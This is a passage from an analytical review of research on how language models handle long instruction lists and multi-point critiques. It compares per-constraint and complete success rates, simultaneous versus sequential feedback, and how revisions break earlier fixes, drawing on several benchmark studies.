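Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six simultaneous constraints fits the two best models on this benchmark, but it is a poor general rule. A model that satisfies 72% of constraints will fully satisfy fewer than half of lists of three, even if adding constraints doesn't make it worse at following each one. With easier constraints, the older o3-mini fully satisfied 78% of lists of ten. According to Kutomanov's review, GPT-5 in reasoning mode passed 77.9% of the dialogues in AdvancedIF, where experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each dialogue and an answer had to meet them all. That figure may be generous because a model did the grading, but it is hard to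 reconcile with a fixed limit of six.

In the fitted curve for complete success, each added constraint removes about 31% of the complete answers that remain, and the loss doesn't suddenly speed up at any particular length. Vasileva also calls the decline a phase transition, although that term from physics describes an abrupt change such as freezing.

Token limits also account for part of the steepest declines. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens per response, including written reasoning. When Vasileva raised the limit for DeepSeek V4 Pro, its per-constraint rate fell by about 12% with each added constraint instead of 27%. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A longer list calls for more reasoning, so a tight limit can make a model appear unable to handle many constraints.

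### Why more answers succeed than the average predicts

In Vasileva's figures for eight constraints, the per-constraint success rate was about 41%. If failures were independent, the rate of meeting all eight would be 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. The observed rate was 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

The formula fails here because 41% is an average over very different cases, with successes clustered in some answers and failures in others. If two equally common groups of answers satisfied each constraint 80% and 2% of the time, the average would be 41%. The first group would satisfy all eight constraints 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time and the second almost never, so the overall rate would be about 8%. The average of *p*ᵏ is always at least as large as the *k*th power of the average, because high powers give more weight to the strong cases.

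Differences between models produce some of this clustering. At eight constraints, the per-constraint rates range from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. If each model met constraints independently, its chance of meeting all eight would be its per-constraint rate raised to the eighth power. Those chances average about 1.5% across the 15 models, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that. Combining different models therefore explains a good part of the gap, but the observed rate is still nearly four times this estimate.

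The remainder must come from within individual models. GPT-5.5 followed 86% of the constraints in lists of six. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. Under the same assumption, Claude 4.7 Opus would have followed every constraint in 33% of lists of five, but it also did so at least half the time.

One model's failures might bunch together for several reasons. Some prompts happen to get eight easy constraints and others eight hard ones. Some constraints depend on the same feature of the text, so an answer with the wrong number of sentences can fail every constraint that relies on the sentence count. A refusal can also fail many constraints at once, and Vasileva found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused in about half of the cases where they failed a satisfiable prompt.

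Formatting errors have the same effect. Models had to put their final answer between markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses. When the markers were missing, the program graded everything the model had written, including its reasoning, and many constraints failed together. When Gemini marked its answer, it tended to satisfy every constraint. Vasileva attributes this pattern, and a similar one for DeepSeek, to whether the answer was marked rather than to skill with long lists.

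Even so, Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent. The evidence is the correlation between failures on two constraints in the same answer, which is 0 when there is no connection and 1 when they always fail together. It averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints, but even small correlations add up over a list. Suppose every pair had a correlation of 0.067 and the success rate for each constraint were 41%. Under a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary from answer to answer, complete success on eight constraints would be about 0.5%, or six times the figure for independent failures. Vasileva also took the median across models for each pair, so a minority of models with strongly clustered failures would barely affect the result.

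Vasileva acknowledges the gap in an appendix to the same paper, which compares the rate of complete success with the product of the individual pass rates. The rate of complete success is higher at every length from 1 to 11, by 26 percentage points with one constraint and about 4 with eight. Clustering can't explain the 26-point difference, because a single constraint has nothing to cluster with. The difference probably arises because the pass rates are averages over all list lengths, which makes the product too low for short lists. This bias should be small at eight constraints, so the 4-point difference is better evidence that failures cluster. Vasileva considers whether models might concentrate harder on certain prompts, but rejects the idea and attributes the excess to the base rates.

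Fixes to critique points may cluster in the same way, in which case *p*ᵏ would underestimate the complete-fix rate.

### Do instructions interfere with one another?

As a list of instructions grows, any model that sometimes fails will almost inevitably follow the whole list less often. Only a fall in the per-constraint rate, the share of individual instructions followed, is evidence that each instruction becomes harder to follow in a longer list, and some studies have found no such fall.

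In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. A third of the problems came with one constraint on the form of the answer, a third with two and a third with three. As constraints were added, the share of answers that met every constraint fell for every model, but the share of individual constraints met stayed level or rose.

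Multiplying probabilities is enough to explain a result like this. The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied 67% of constraints on average. If that rate were the same regardless of the number of constraints, and failures were independent, the model would satisfy every constraint in 67% of problems with one constraint, 45% with two and 30% with three, or 47% overall. Its actual overall rate was 51%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may even help a model follow each one. But the longer lists may have contained easier constraints, because they sampled the pairs and triples at random after removing incompatible combinations. They also stopped at three constraints, and steady performance up to that point doesn't rule out a later fall. In Vasileva's tests, Claude 4.7 Opus improved from 79% with one constraint to 85% with three, then fell to 66% with eight.

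Harada and colleagues' programming tasks provide a longer counterexample. GPT-4o followed 93% of style rules when given one and 94% when given six. The rate at which it followed every rule still dropped from 93% to 68%, almost exactly what would be expected if it had a 94% chance of following each of six rules independently. On the writing tasks, however, the same model's success rate per instruction fell by nine points. Whether each instruction gets harder to follow evidently depends on the instructions as well as on the model.

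A falling per-constraint rate is also ambiguous, as Kutomanov explains at length. The model may fail more often because it loses track of a longer list, or because the task has become harder for any writer. When all the constraints apply to one text, each new one narrows the range of answers that would satisfy the others. For example, the editor's demand to cut the canal entry to 40 words is easy to meet if anything can go, but harder if the entry must also gain the name of the country and the length of the canal. The usual benchmarks don't separate these two causes, even when their designers remove outright contradictions.

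Kutomanov uses a task in which the instructions don't affect one another. The model receives a stream of unrelated nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and must replace every "lake" with "stone" while leaving other words alone. No rule produces a word that another rule would change, so each replacement depends on only one rule. A program checks each replacement. Any drop in accuracy as the list grows can therefore be attributed to the model rather than to conflicts between rules.

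So far Kutomanov has measured one model, GPT-4o mini, using lists of 1 to 256 rules for replacing words and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. The model had 642,430 replacements to make in total. Its "instruction capacity", the number of rules it could follow while getting 95% of replacements right, was about 37 or 38. When every word in the text needed replacing, the capacity was about 18 or 19. The model destroyed the structure of the text in all nine attempts with 256 rules.

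Models were less likely to make a replacement correctly as the list of rules grew, even after controlling for the length of the text, the share of words to replace and each rule's position in the list. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which cut the odds by about a third. A model that got 95% of replacements right would drop to about 92.5% after one doubling. Doubling the length of the text had a larger effect, lowering the log-odds by 1.60 once the text was longer than roughly 270 words.

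The capacity of 37 rules refers to single replacements, not to whole texts. If each of the 37 rules applied once, with an independent 95% chance of success, the model would get the whole text right only 15% of the time.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024, and swapping nouns in a meaningless text takes none of the judgement needed to revise a draft. But the experiment shows that, for at least one model, a longer list of instructions lowers accuracy even when the instructions don't interfere with each other. Points in a critique often do interfere, so a model revising a draft could struggle with both the number of points and the conflicts between them.

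## Do longer critiques leave more problems unfixed?

Longer critiques leave more problems unfixed in total, but models don't always fix a smaller share of the problems raised. When Chen and colleagues asked research agents to add between one and four missing items to a report, the agents added about 90% of the items however many the critique named. At that rate, a critique that names one item leaves an average of 0.1 items missing, and a critique that names four leaves 0.4.

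Each instruction in a list is often harder for a model to follow when the list is long. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same effect in critiques. A small model improved the completeness of summaries less when the feedback also covered accuracy and conciseness.

### Removing words from a sentence

An early experiment could have tested whether the number of points in a critique matters. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave models sentences containing one to ten insults and told them to remove one, two or three specific insults without changing anything else. For example, a model might be told to remove the word "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

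The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 38.5% right. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, got 35.6%, and none of the smaller models reached 9%. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, the largest GPT-3 again got 38.5%.

The 2022 report gives only this overall average, not separate results for prompts naming one, two or three words, so it doesn't show whether models completed fewer prompts when more words were named. From the description of the test, there seem to have been 1,350 prompts, of which 500 named one word, 450 named two and 400 named three. A model that removed each word correctly 58% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 58% of the one-word prompts, 34% of the two-word prompts and 20% of the three-word prompts, or 38.5% overall. A model that completed 38.5% of each group would have the same average.

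Exact matching makes the score even harder to interpret. The target for the example is "You are such a nice person and an idiot", which drops both commas and an "and a" as well as the word "jerk", so a model that deleted only "jerk" would have failed.

The 2022 study also included a more realistic task, with critiques that often made several points. Two of the researchers criticised InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers used the one whose text was most similar to the feedback. In 72% of cases, this revision incorporated more than one point.

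Some of these revisions were partial corrections. One critique asked the model to say that a couple had been together for seven months, that the man was not passionate and didn't want sex, and that the woman was frustrated but thought she was in love. The selected revision added her frustration but left out how long they had been together, that the man didn't want sex, and that the woman thought she was in love. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, which left little room for these details. If a summary reached the limit partway through a sentence, the researchers deleted that sentence.

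In the 2023 study, where each critique named only the most important shortcoming, the selected revision fixed it 57.4% of the time. Fixing at least two of several points is not the same as fixing one particular point, so the two figures don't show that models handle longer critiques better. The studies also differed in who wrote the feedback, with the researchers writing it in the earlier study and crowd workers in the later one. Each summary had 20 candidate revisions in the earlier study and five in the later one.

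### Feedback on one quality or three

Yun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving a model the same kind of feedback both on its own and alongside other feedback. They started with summaries of documents from nine subject areas, written by nine different systems. An automatic grader called FineSurE checked each summary for three qualities:

- Faithfulness: whether each sentence agrees with the source document.
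- Completeness: whether the summary includes the document's key facts.
- Conciseness: whether each sentence contains key information without needless detail.

The feedback listed the sentences that needed fixing and the key facts that were missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, then revised the summary. In some runs the prompt contained feedback on only one quality, and in others it contained feedback on all three. FineSurE graded the revisions, this time using GPT-4o as its underlying model.

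The researchers also varied the quality of the feedback. FineSurE produced the weaker feedback when run on Llama 3.1 8B and the better feedback when run on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the gain from each kind of feedback, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Quality | Score before revision | Weaker feedback, this quality only | Weaker feedback, all three | Better feedback, this quality only | Better feedback, all three |
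|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 46.4 | +15.6 | +9.6 | +19.8 | +13.6 |
| Conciseness | 76.4 | +9.9 | +7.2 | +10.5 | +8.4 |
| Faithfulness | 78.0 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +4.2 | +5.3 |

Completeness lost the most. With the weaker feedback, its gain was only about 62% of what it was when the feedback addressed completeness alone. The figure for conciseness was 73%. The result for faithfulness is less clear, because the difference is small with the weaker feedback and reverses with the better feedback.

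The summaries scored slightly higher overall when the model saw only the feedback on completeness than when it saw feedback on all three qualities. With the weaker feedback, the average of the three scores rose to 73.8 for completeness alone and 73.2 for all three. With the better feedback, the averages were 76.6 and 76.0. The additional complaints made the summaries more concise but less complete.

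### Dropped points or competing aims?

A smaller gain doesn't prove that the model ignored part of the feedback. The scores are for whole summaries, so they don't show which missing facts the model added or which sentences it corrected. The model could have acted on every complaint and still scored lower, because improving one quality can damage another.

If a sentence in a summary contains a key fact and a wrong date, deleting the sentence removes both the error and the key fact. Replacing only the date would keep the fact. Yun and colleagues found this kind of loss when they tested DCR and ACUEval, two earlier methods that correct only factual errors. The methods made summaries more faithful but lowered their completeness by 3.6 and 2.6 points, respectively.

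The runs with feedback on a single quality give a rough idea of how much such side effects matter. With the weaker feedback, complaints about faithfulness lowered completeness by 0.5 points and complaints about conciseness lowered it by 2.2. If these effects added up, they would account for 2.7 of the 6.0 points that completeness lost when the model saw all the feedback together. With the better feedback, complaints about faithfulness raised completeness by 0.7 points and complaints about conciseness lowered it by 0.9, so together they would account for only 0.2 of the 6.2 points lost.

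Some conflicts might appear only when the model receives the complaints together. A complaint about wordiness could keep the model from adding a sentence needed to address another complaint. The runs with feedback on conciseness alone couldn't show this, because nobody had asked the model to add anything.

Still, completeness and conciseness are less incompatible than they sound. FineSurE scores conciseness sentence by sentence, so adding a sentence that contains a key fact needn't lower the score. When the model was given only the feedback on completeness, its conciseness score also rose by 2.6 points.

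A second result also suggests that the problem lay with the model. Yun and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which a larger model reasoned through the feedback, checked whether it was correct and reconsidered edits that caused conflicts. With the weaker feedback on all three qualities, this copy raised completeness by 13.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the original model. Conciseness rose by 7.0 points, almost the same as before, and faithfulness by 4.7. The training recovered most of the lost completeness with little loss in the other two qualities, so the original model had either overlooked some of the missing facts or handled the conflicts badly.

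The experiment also doesn't separate the length of a critique from its mix of requests. Feedback on three qualities usually contains more individual complaints than feedback on one, but it also mixes requests to correct, add and cut. The results therefore don't show how the model would have handled a long critique with only one kind of request, such as a list of twelve missing facts.

### From one request to four

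Chen and colleagues varied the number of requests but kept the type of request much the same. Their evaluation, MR DRE, tests deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The five agents were OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mainly on GPT-4.1 mini), Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. All are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

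Each research question came with a rubric written by experts. The average rubric had between 13 and 26 criteria, depending on which of three collections the question came from. To test longer critiques, the researchers used 75 questions on which every agent's first report had failed at least four criteria. They chose *k* of the failed criteria at random, with *k* ranging from 1 to 4, and had GPT-4.1 mini turn them into a message a user might write.

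One message about a plan for a food business contained three requests: a marketing strategy covering at least four channels, staffing details for each of three types of restaurant, and contact details and rough costs for some design firms.

The incorporation rate is the share of these *k* requests that the revised report fully meets. A few criteria describe material that a report should leave out, such as misinformation, and the revision meets those by removing it. Every critique in a given run contains the same number of requests, so the average rate across reports equals the share of all requests fully met, which makes it a per-point fix rate.

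The rate averaged about 90% and showed no overall decline as the number of requests, *k*, rose from 1 to 4. Individual agents' rates were all between about 85% and 95%. OpenAI's agent fell from 92% with one request to 87% with four, but the other agents did at least as well with four requests as with one.

The reports also became more complete, and the agents damaged less of their existing content. In the next table, coverage is the share of the rubric that a report satisfies, weighted by importance, with half credit for partly met criteria. The break rate is again the share of previously met criteria that the revision made worse.

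| Agent | Coverage of draft | Coverage, 1 request | Coverage, 2 requests | Coverage, 3 requests | Coverage, 4 requests | Break rate, 1 request | Break rate, 4 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 50.0% | 46.3% | 58.3% | 63.8% | 70.3% | 30% | 15% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 59.4% | 52.1% | 65.6% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 33% | 19% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 50.8% | 41.1% | 49.5% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 44% | 30% |
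| Tongyi Deep Research | 46.8% | 45.7% | 52.8% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 29% | 25% |
| DR Tulu | 50.1% | 50.7% | 60.9% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 26% | 9% |

After a single request, four of the five agents produced a report worse than the draft by this measure. They usually added what the user wanted but lost more elsewhere than they gained. With four requests, every agent's report improved by at least ten points.

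Coverage was on average 21 points higher after four requests than after one. Chen and colleagues calculate that an agent that fulfilled three requests and broke nothing would gain 18 to 21 points, so the three extra requests could account for nearly all of the difference. The higher coverage is therefore not evidence that agents handle each request better when they receive more of them.

More surprisingly, the average break rate fell from about 32% with one request to about 20% with four. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix, but they haven't established why. The way they calculate the rate may exaggerate the effect, because a criterion that the draft half met can be one of the requests and also count as something the revision could break. Longer critiques cover more of these criteria, and an agent is unlikely to make something worse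 when the user has just asked for more of it. This overlap probably can't explain the whole fall, especially for DR Tulu, whose break rate dropped from 26% to 9%.

### How much a steady 90% can show

Agents can incorporate the same share of requests from long and short critiques, yet complete the long ones less often. At a constant incorporation rate of 90%, 90% of revisions are complete when the critique makes one request. When it makes four, anywhere from 60% to 90% could be complete, and the figure would be about 66% if the misses were independent.

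The MR DRE experiment might also have missed a small decline. In Harada and colleagues' tests of instruction lists, GPT-4o's success rate per instruction fell by nine percentage points between one instruction and ten. If it fell evenly, it dropped three points between one instruction and four. With five agents and 75 questions, MR DRE's incorporation rate for single requests has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points. The MR DRE results are therefore good evidence against a steep fall over this range, but they are compatible with a slow one like GPT-4o's.

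There is also some doubt about the grading, because GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the requests and judged whether the agents had fulfilled them. A revision that echoed the model's wording may have had an advantage. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 96% of them. But these verdicts all concerned criteria that the model had marked as satisfied in the draft and broken in the revision, so the check supports the break rate more than the incorporation rate.

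### Why did the summaries suffer when the reports didn't?

The most likely explanation is that meeting one request to add content to a long report doesn't stop an agent from meeting the others. An agent that adds a marketing strategy can still add staffing details, because MR DRE doesn't penalise length. Sonar's reports averaged 9,452 tokens, about twice as long as the other agents', which helped it achieve the highest coverage.

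A summary has much less room. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, the model had to add facts while removing needless detail. In the 2022 experiment on Reddit posts, the 48-token limit could make it impossible to include everything. The editor's 40-word limit for the canal entry similarly conflicts with requests for more facts.

The two studies also score success differently. If a revision adds a missing fact that the critique asked for but deletes another key fact, MR DRE would record one fulfilled request and one broken criterion. In Yun and colleagues' scores, the two changes would cancel out, leaving completeness unchanged. Some problems that look unfixed in the summaries may therefore be new ones, created when the revision removed facts that the original summary had included.

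Differences between the models may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than the models behind some of the research agents, though size doesn't obviously explain the results. In Harada and colleagues' writing tests, the same small model was less reliable than GPT-4o throughout, but its success rate per instruction fell only about one point more than GPT-4o's as the lists grew. In Chen and colleagues' trial of o3 Deep Research, the stronger research agent did no better, fulfilling 8 of 10 single requests, but ten questions are too few to show much about the effect of model strength.

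Finally, four requests may be too few for a decline to appear. Fu and colleagues found no decline in the share of constraints met when there were three or fewer, and many of the clearest losses on instruction lists came with eight, ten or more instructions. A review with a dozen comments is well outside the range that MR DRE tested.

### Correcting a draft is different from obeying a list

Even perfect data on how models follow instruction lists wouldn't predict how they handle critiques of the same length. An instruction list usually mixes easy requirements with hard ones, but a critique leaves out everything the draft got right, so it tends to contain the ones that are hard for the model. If a model follows nine of ten instructions in its first draft, the critique will contain only the tenth.

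A model can fail to fix a problem even when the critique is very short. In one of Yen and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI made painting irrelevant, and the model answered instead of declining. The feedback pointed this out. In four revisions, GPT-5.2 kept arguing that painting was relevant and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added a refusal in its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

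The opposite can also happen, because a critique directs the model's attention to specific problems. If the original request said to mention Egypt and the model left it out while writing about ships and fuel, it may easily add the country once the editor asks for it.

This selection of failed requirements also makes it hard to learn much from ordinary conversations. People tend to write long critiques of bad drafts, and bad drafts are more common when the task is hard. If models left a larger share of problems unfixed after long critiques, task difficulty could be the reason. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting drafts with at least four failures and choosing at random which failures to mention. Yun and colleagues instead gave different amounts of feedback on the same summaries.

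A model that revises a draft must also find the fault. This was easy in the word-removal task, which named the word, and Yun and colleagues' feedback identified the sentences that needed work. Many human critics are less specific. When the editor of the canal entry says that the tone is too chatty, the model has to notice "honestly", "slog", "loads of time" and "a ton of fuel". If it changes only two of the four phrases, the problem is only partly fixed. A model told before its first draft to write formally doesn't have to do this search.

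A model revising a draft, unlike one writing from scratch, has to fix some passages without damaging others. The agents in MR DRE were much better at making requested changes than at preserving what already worked. When given a single request, they fulfilled it about nine times in ten, but their revisions did worse than their drafts on about a third of the criteria that the drafts had at least partly met. A study that measured only whether agents followed the critique would have missed most of what went wrong.

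Critique points also vary far more in size than the constraints in most instruction tests, which usually need only one check each. Correcting the year in the canal entry means changing one number, while changing its tone means rewriting most of its sentences. In the message about the food business, the first of the three requests was for at least four marketing channels and a note on how each would help the brand. Splitting that request into separate points would make the critique longer without changing the amount of work for the agent.

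## Is it better to give the points together or one at a time?

Models have usually done better when they received all the points together (simultaneous feedback) than when they received one per round (sequential feedback), although few of the relevant tests used current models. Sequential feedback lets the model concentrate on one point at a time, but the model may undo that fix in any later round. In some experiments, each sequential round covers one kind of point rather than a single point.

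Suppose the editor of the canal entry sends the four points in separate messages. The model corrects the year, then adds Egypt and the canal's length, then removes the slang, and finally cuts the entry to 40 words. In that last round, it may well delete the canal's length, which it added two rounds earlier. If the model had all four points from the start, it could save room for the canal's length.

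### The same feedback delivered in three ways

The most direct comparison comes from the summary experiment by Yun and colleagues. They delivered the feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in three ways, which differ in what the model could see:

- **One quality per round, in a fresh session.** The first prompt contains the source document, the summary and the feedback on faithfulness. A new session then shows the model the document, its revised summary and the feedback on completeness, and a third session does the same for conciseness. The model never sees the earlier feedback, so it can't tell which sentences it has just corrected or added.
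- **One quality per round, with memory.** The three rounds take place in the same order but in one conversation, so the model can see the earlier feedback and its own earlier revisions.
- **All at once.** A single prompt contains the document, the summary and all the feedback, and the model revises the summary once.

The table shows how many points each method added to the original scores, using the weaker of the two sets of feedback.

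| Delivery | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quality per round, fresh session | +0.4 | +5.1 | +8.4 | +4.7 |
| One quality per round, with memory | +0.9 | +6.8 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| All at once | +2.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 | +6.3 |

When feedback comes in separate rounds, a later round can undo part of an earlier round's improvement, and completeness shows this most clearly. Feedback on completeness alone raised the completeness score by 15.6 points, but in the fresh sessions, where a round on conciseness followed, the final gain was only 5.1. If the completeness round worked about as well as it does alone, the conciseness round removed roughly ten points of the improvement. The same conciseness feedback lowered completeness by only 2.2 points when the model applied it to the original summaries. The model seems to have cut many of the facts it had just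 added, which the third prompt did not mark as important.

The model preserved its earlier fixes slightly better when it could see the previous requests. Faithfulness and completeness both ended higher than in the fresh sessions, but conciseness gained less than half as much, and the average score was lower. A model that can see why it added a sentence may be less likely to cut it.

Sending all the feedback at once still worked best when Yun and colleagues used the better feedback and shuffled the order of the rounds for each summary. The average score was 76.7, compared with 75.1 with fresh sessions and 74.3 with memory. These gaps are almost the same as before, so the advantage did not depend on the weaker feedback or the fixed order.

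The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sequential methods, though. All three methods started from the same feedback, which described the original summary. By the third round, the model might be reading complaints about sentences it had already rewritten, while nobody had checked the new ones. A person who sends one point at a time would normally read the latest version before sending the next one. A single round could also contain several points, since the feedback on completeness could list several missing facts.

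### Applying some corrections first

An editor can also mix the two approaches. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with mathematics problems, which the model solved by writing short Python programs. Separate critics each looked for one kind of error: faulty syntax, misleading variable names, redundant information, mistakes of common sense and missing steps.

The model applied feedback on syntax and variable names immediately ("eager refinement"). The other critics then read the corrected program, and the model received their comments in one combined message ("lazy refinement").

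Names were handled first because other comments can refer to them. Suppose one critic says that the variable "x" should be called "apples", and another says that "x" shouldn't include the pears. If the model acts on both at once, it may rename the variable in one line and use the old name in another, so the program no longer runs. If it renames the variable first, the second critic reads the new program and uses the new name.

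Nathani and colleagues pooled the remaining comments mainly for efficiency, because revising separately for each critic would mean rewriting the solution many times. But in 2023 a long set of comments could exceed the amount of text a model could read, so they deleted any comment that merely approved a step.

They compared the mixed method with purely eager and purely lazy versions on 100 school mathematics problems containing irrelevant information. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved.

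| Model | Before revision | Mixed | All comments pooled | Each comment applied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 67 | 66 | 66 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 73 | 78 | 69 | 73 |

The mixed method looks better with ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. It beat the purely eager version by five problems, and with GPT-3.5 the three methods practically tied. All three also left GPT-3.5 with fewer correct answers than it started with, so at least four correct solutions became wrong under the mixed method.

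Nathani and colleagues also ran a version that stopped as soon as the answer was correct, to separate this damage from the benefits of revision. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of problems with the mixed method, 85% with the purely eager one and 81% with the purely lazy one. Someone revising a real draft has no perfect signal that it is correct, and these runs also allowed up to four rounds instead of two. The ChatGPT results differ too little to rank the methods, since the mixed method with this stopping rule scored 81% in this comparison and 84% in another ablation on 100 problems.

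The researchers couldn't stop running a critic once it found no more errors, because edits prompted by another critic might bring an error back. For example, the model might delete a seemingly redundant line that contained a necessary step.

### What later rounds do to earlier fixes

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of loss in their research agents. They sent one request per round for three rounds, so each agent wrote a draft (turn 1) and three revisions (turns 2 to 4). In each revision, the agents met about 90% of the newest requests. But the share of all requests so far that Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research satisfied fell from 90% at turn 2 to 66% at turn 4.

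The 66% figure includes the newest request, so it overstates how often Sonar still satisfied the older ones. If Sonar met about 90% of the requests in the last round, it still satisfied only about 54% of those from the two rounds before. Unlike in the summary experiment, which used fresh sessions, Sonar had the earlier feedback in its context throughout.

By turn 4, the five agents' reports also covered less of the rubric than they would have if the agents had met every request and broken nothing. The shortfall ranged from 9 percentage points for OpenAI's agent to 26 for Sonar. We can roughly compare this with the experiment in which the same agents received several requests in one message, on the same 75 questions. The estimates for this comparison use the earlier figure of 18 to 21 points for three requests met without any damage.

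| Agent | Draft | After three rounds of one request (estimate) | After one message with three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 50% | 59–62% | 64% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 59% | 51–54% | 69% |

By this estimate, Sonar's report ended up worse than its draft after three separate requests, but about ten points better after three requests in one message. For OpenAI's agent, the difference was small. The comparison isn't controlled, because the simulated user chose each new request after seeing the latest report, so the two experiments used different requests. It also includes damage to material that no request concerned, and three rewrites have more chances to cause such damage than one.

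Similar losses occur in programming. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes, such as checking for invalid input, accepting more kinds of input and adding a cache. After every change, the researchers reran the tests for the original task. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs ended up passing fewer of these tests than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, mostly in the first two rounds.

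Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand and attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21% to the model losing track of earlier requirements. In one common conflict, the model added checks for invalid input that were so strict they also rejected valid input. The requests in this study were new requirements rather than criticisms. Ma and colleagues always sent them one at a time, so the study shows that later rounds do damage but doesn't show that a single message would have done less.

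A test of newer models also suggests that memory isn't the main obstacle. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread format requirements over conversations of four to ten turns and checked whether 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, met them all in the final reply. The models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones, and conversation length made no detectable difference. But the models wrote only the final reply, so they had no earlier fixes of their own to preserve.

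Splitting up a request worked less well in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study. Researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Both models tested became much less reliable with as few as two pieces, and giving all the information at once was the only effective remedy. The result may differ from Xu and colleagues' because the models had to respond before they had the whole request, as a model does when an editor holds back three of four points.

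### Fixing the last fault and breaking another

Sending all the feedback together doesn't prevent this problem if the revision takes several rounds. As the model fixes more of the draft, fewer faults remain, so later rounds start to resemble feedback on one point at a time.

Many revisions in Yen and colleagues' count met every request but still failed because they broke other criteria. GPT-5.2's podcast review shows how a model can keep getting close to a complete answer without reaching it. In five attempts, GPT-5.2 always met 14 of the review's 18 requirements. The table shows how it did on the other four in each attempt.

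| Requirement | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag damaging generalisations about groups | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Flag discriminatory interview questions | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't rewrite content with serious ethical problems | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Use the three status labels | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
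| **Total failed** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

GPT-5.2 met each of the four requirements at least once but never all four in the same attempt. It flagged the generalisations in its second attempt, did not flag them in the next two, and flagged them again in the fifth and last. In that attempt it also offered rewrites of material it should have referred to someone else, which broke a requirement it had met twice before.

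The count of failures doesn't show this turnover. It fell by one between the second and third attempts because GPT-5.2 fixed two faults and reintroduced another. Some of the changes may also come from the grading, because the grader was more lenient about the status labels in the later attempts.

Other models also broke some requirements while fixing others, but eventually passed. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two requirements at first. Its first revision fixed both but broke a requirement about discriminatory questions, its second fixed that one but broke another about dangerous questions, and its third passed. Qwen3.6 Max failed only one requirement at first. Its first revision fixed that one but broke three others, and its second passed.

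A model that fixes each fault separately is especially likely to go back and forth when two requirements conflict. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this failure in DeCRIM, an earlier method that checks an answer against its constraints and repairs the violations. With GPT-4o, fixing a violation of one constraint often broke another that conflicted with it, and this continued until the method ran out of rounds. The paper's method, which works out the conflicts before the model writes anything, resolved up to 19.7 percentage points more of them.

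### How much of the history to keep

In a long exchange, developers must also decide what to show the model from earlier rounds. They often replace the full history with a summary, because having the model reread every earlier attempt takes a lot of compute. Yen and colleagues tested this with pairs of runs that had the same model, task and type of feedback. One run in each pair kept all the earlier attempts, and the other used a summary.

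| Benchmark | Subject | Pairs of runs | Change in success rate with a summary (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical answers | 360 | −14.4 |
| ResearchRubrics | Research reports | 180 | −7.2 |
| CLBench DKR | Specialist knowledge | 180 | −6.1 |
| AdvancedIF | Complex instructions | 200 | −0.5 |
| HumanEval Pro | Programming | 800 | +0.5 |
| MBPP Pro | Programming | 800 | +1.8 |

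The loss on HealthBench is large, but it comes from only two models. Yen and colleagues don't establish why the benchmarks differ. One possibility is that a summary of a long medical answer drops the wording that met particular criteria, so the model has to recreate it and sometimes fails, whereas a short program has less detail to lose. But this wouldn't explain why the summaries did so little harm on AdvancedIF, where answers also have to meet several criteria.

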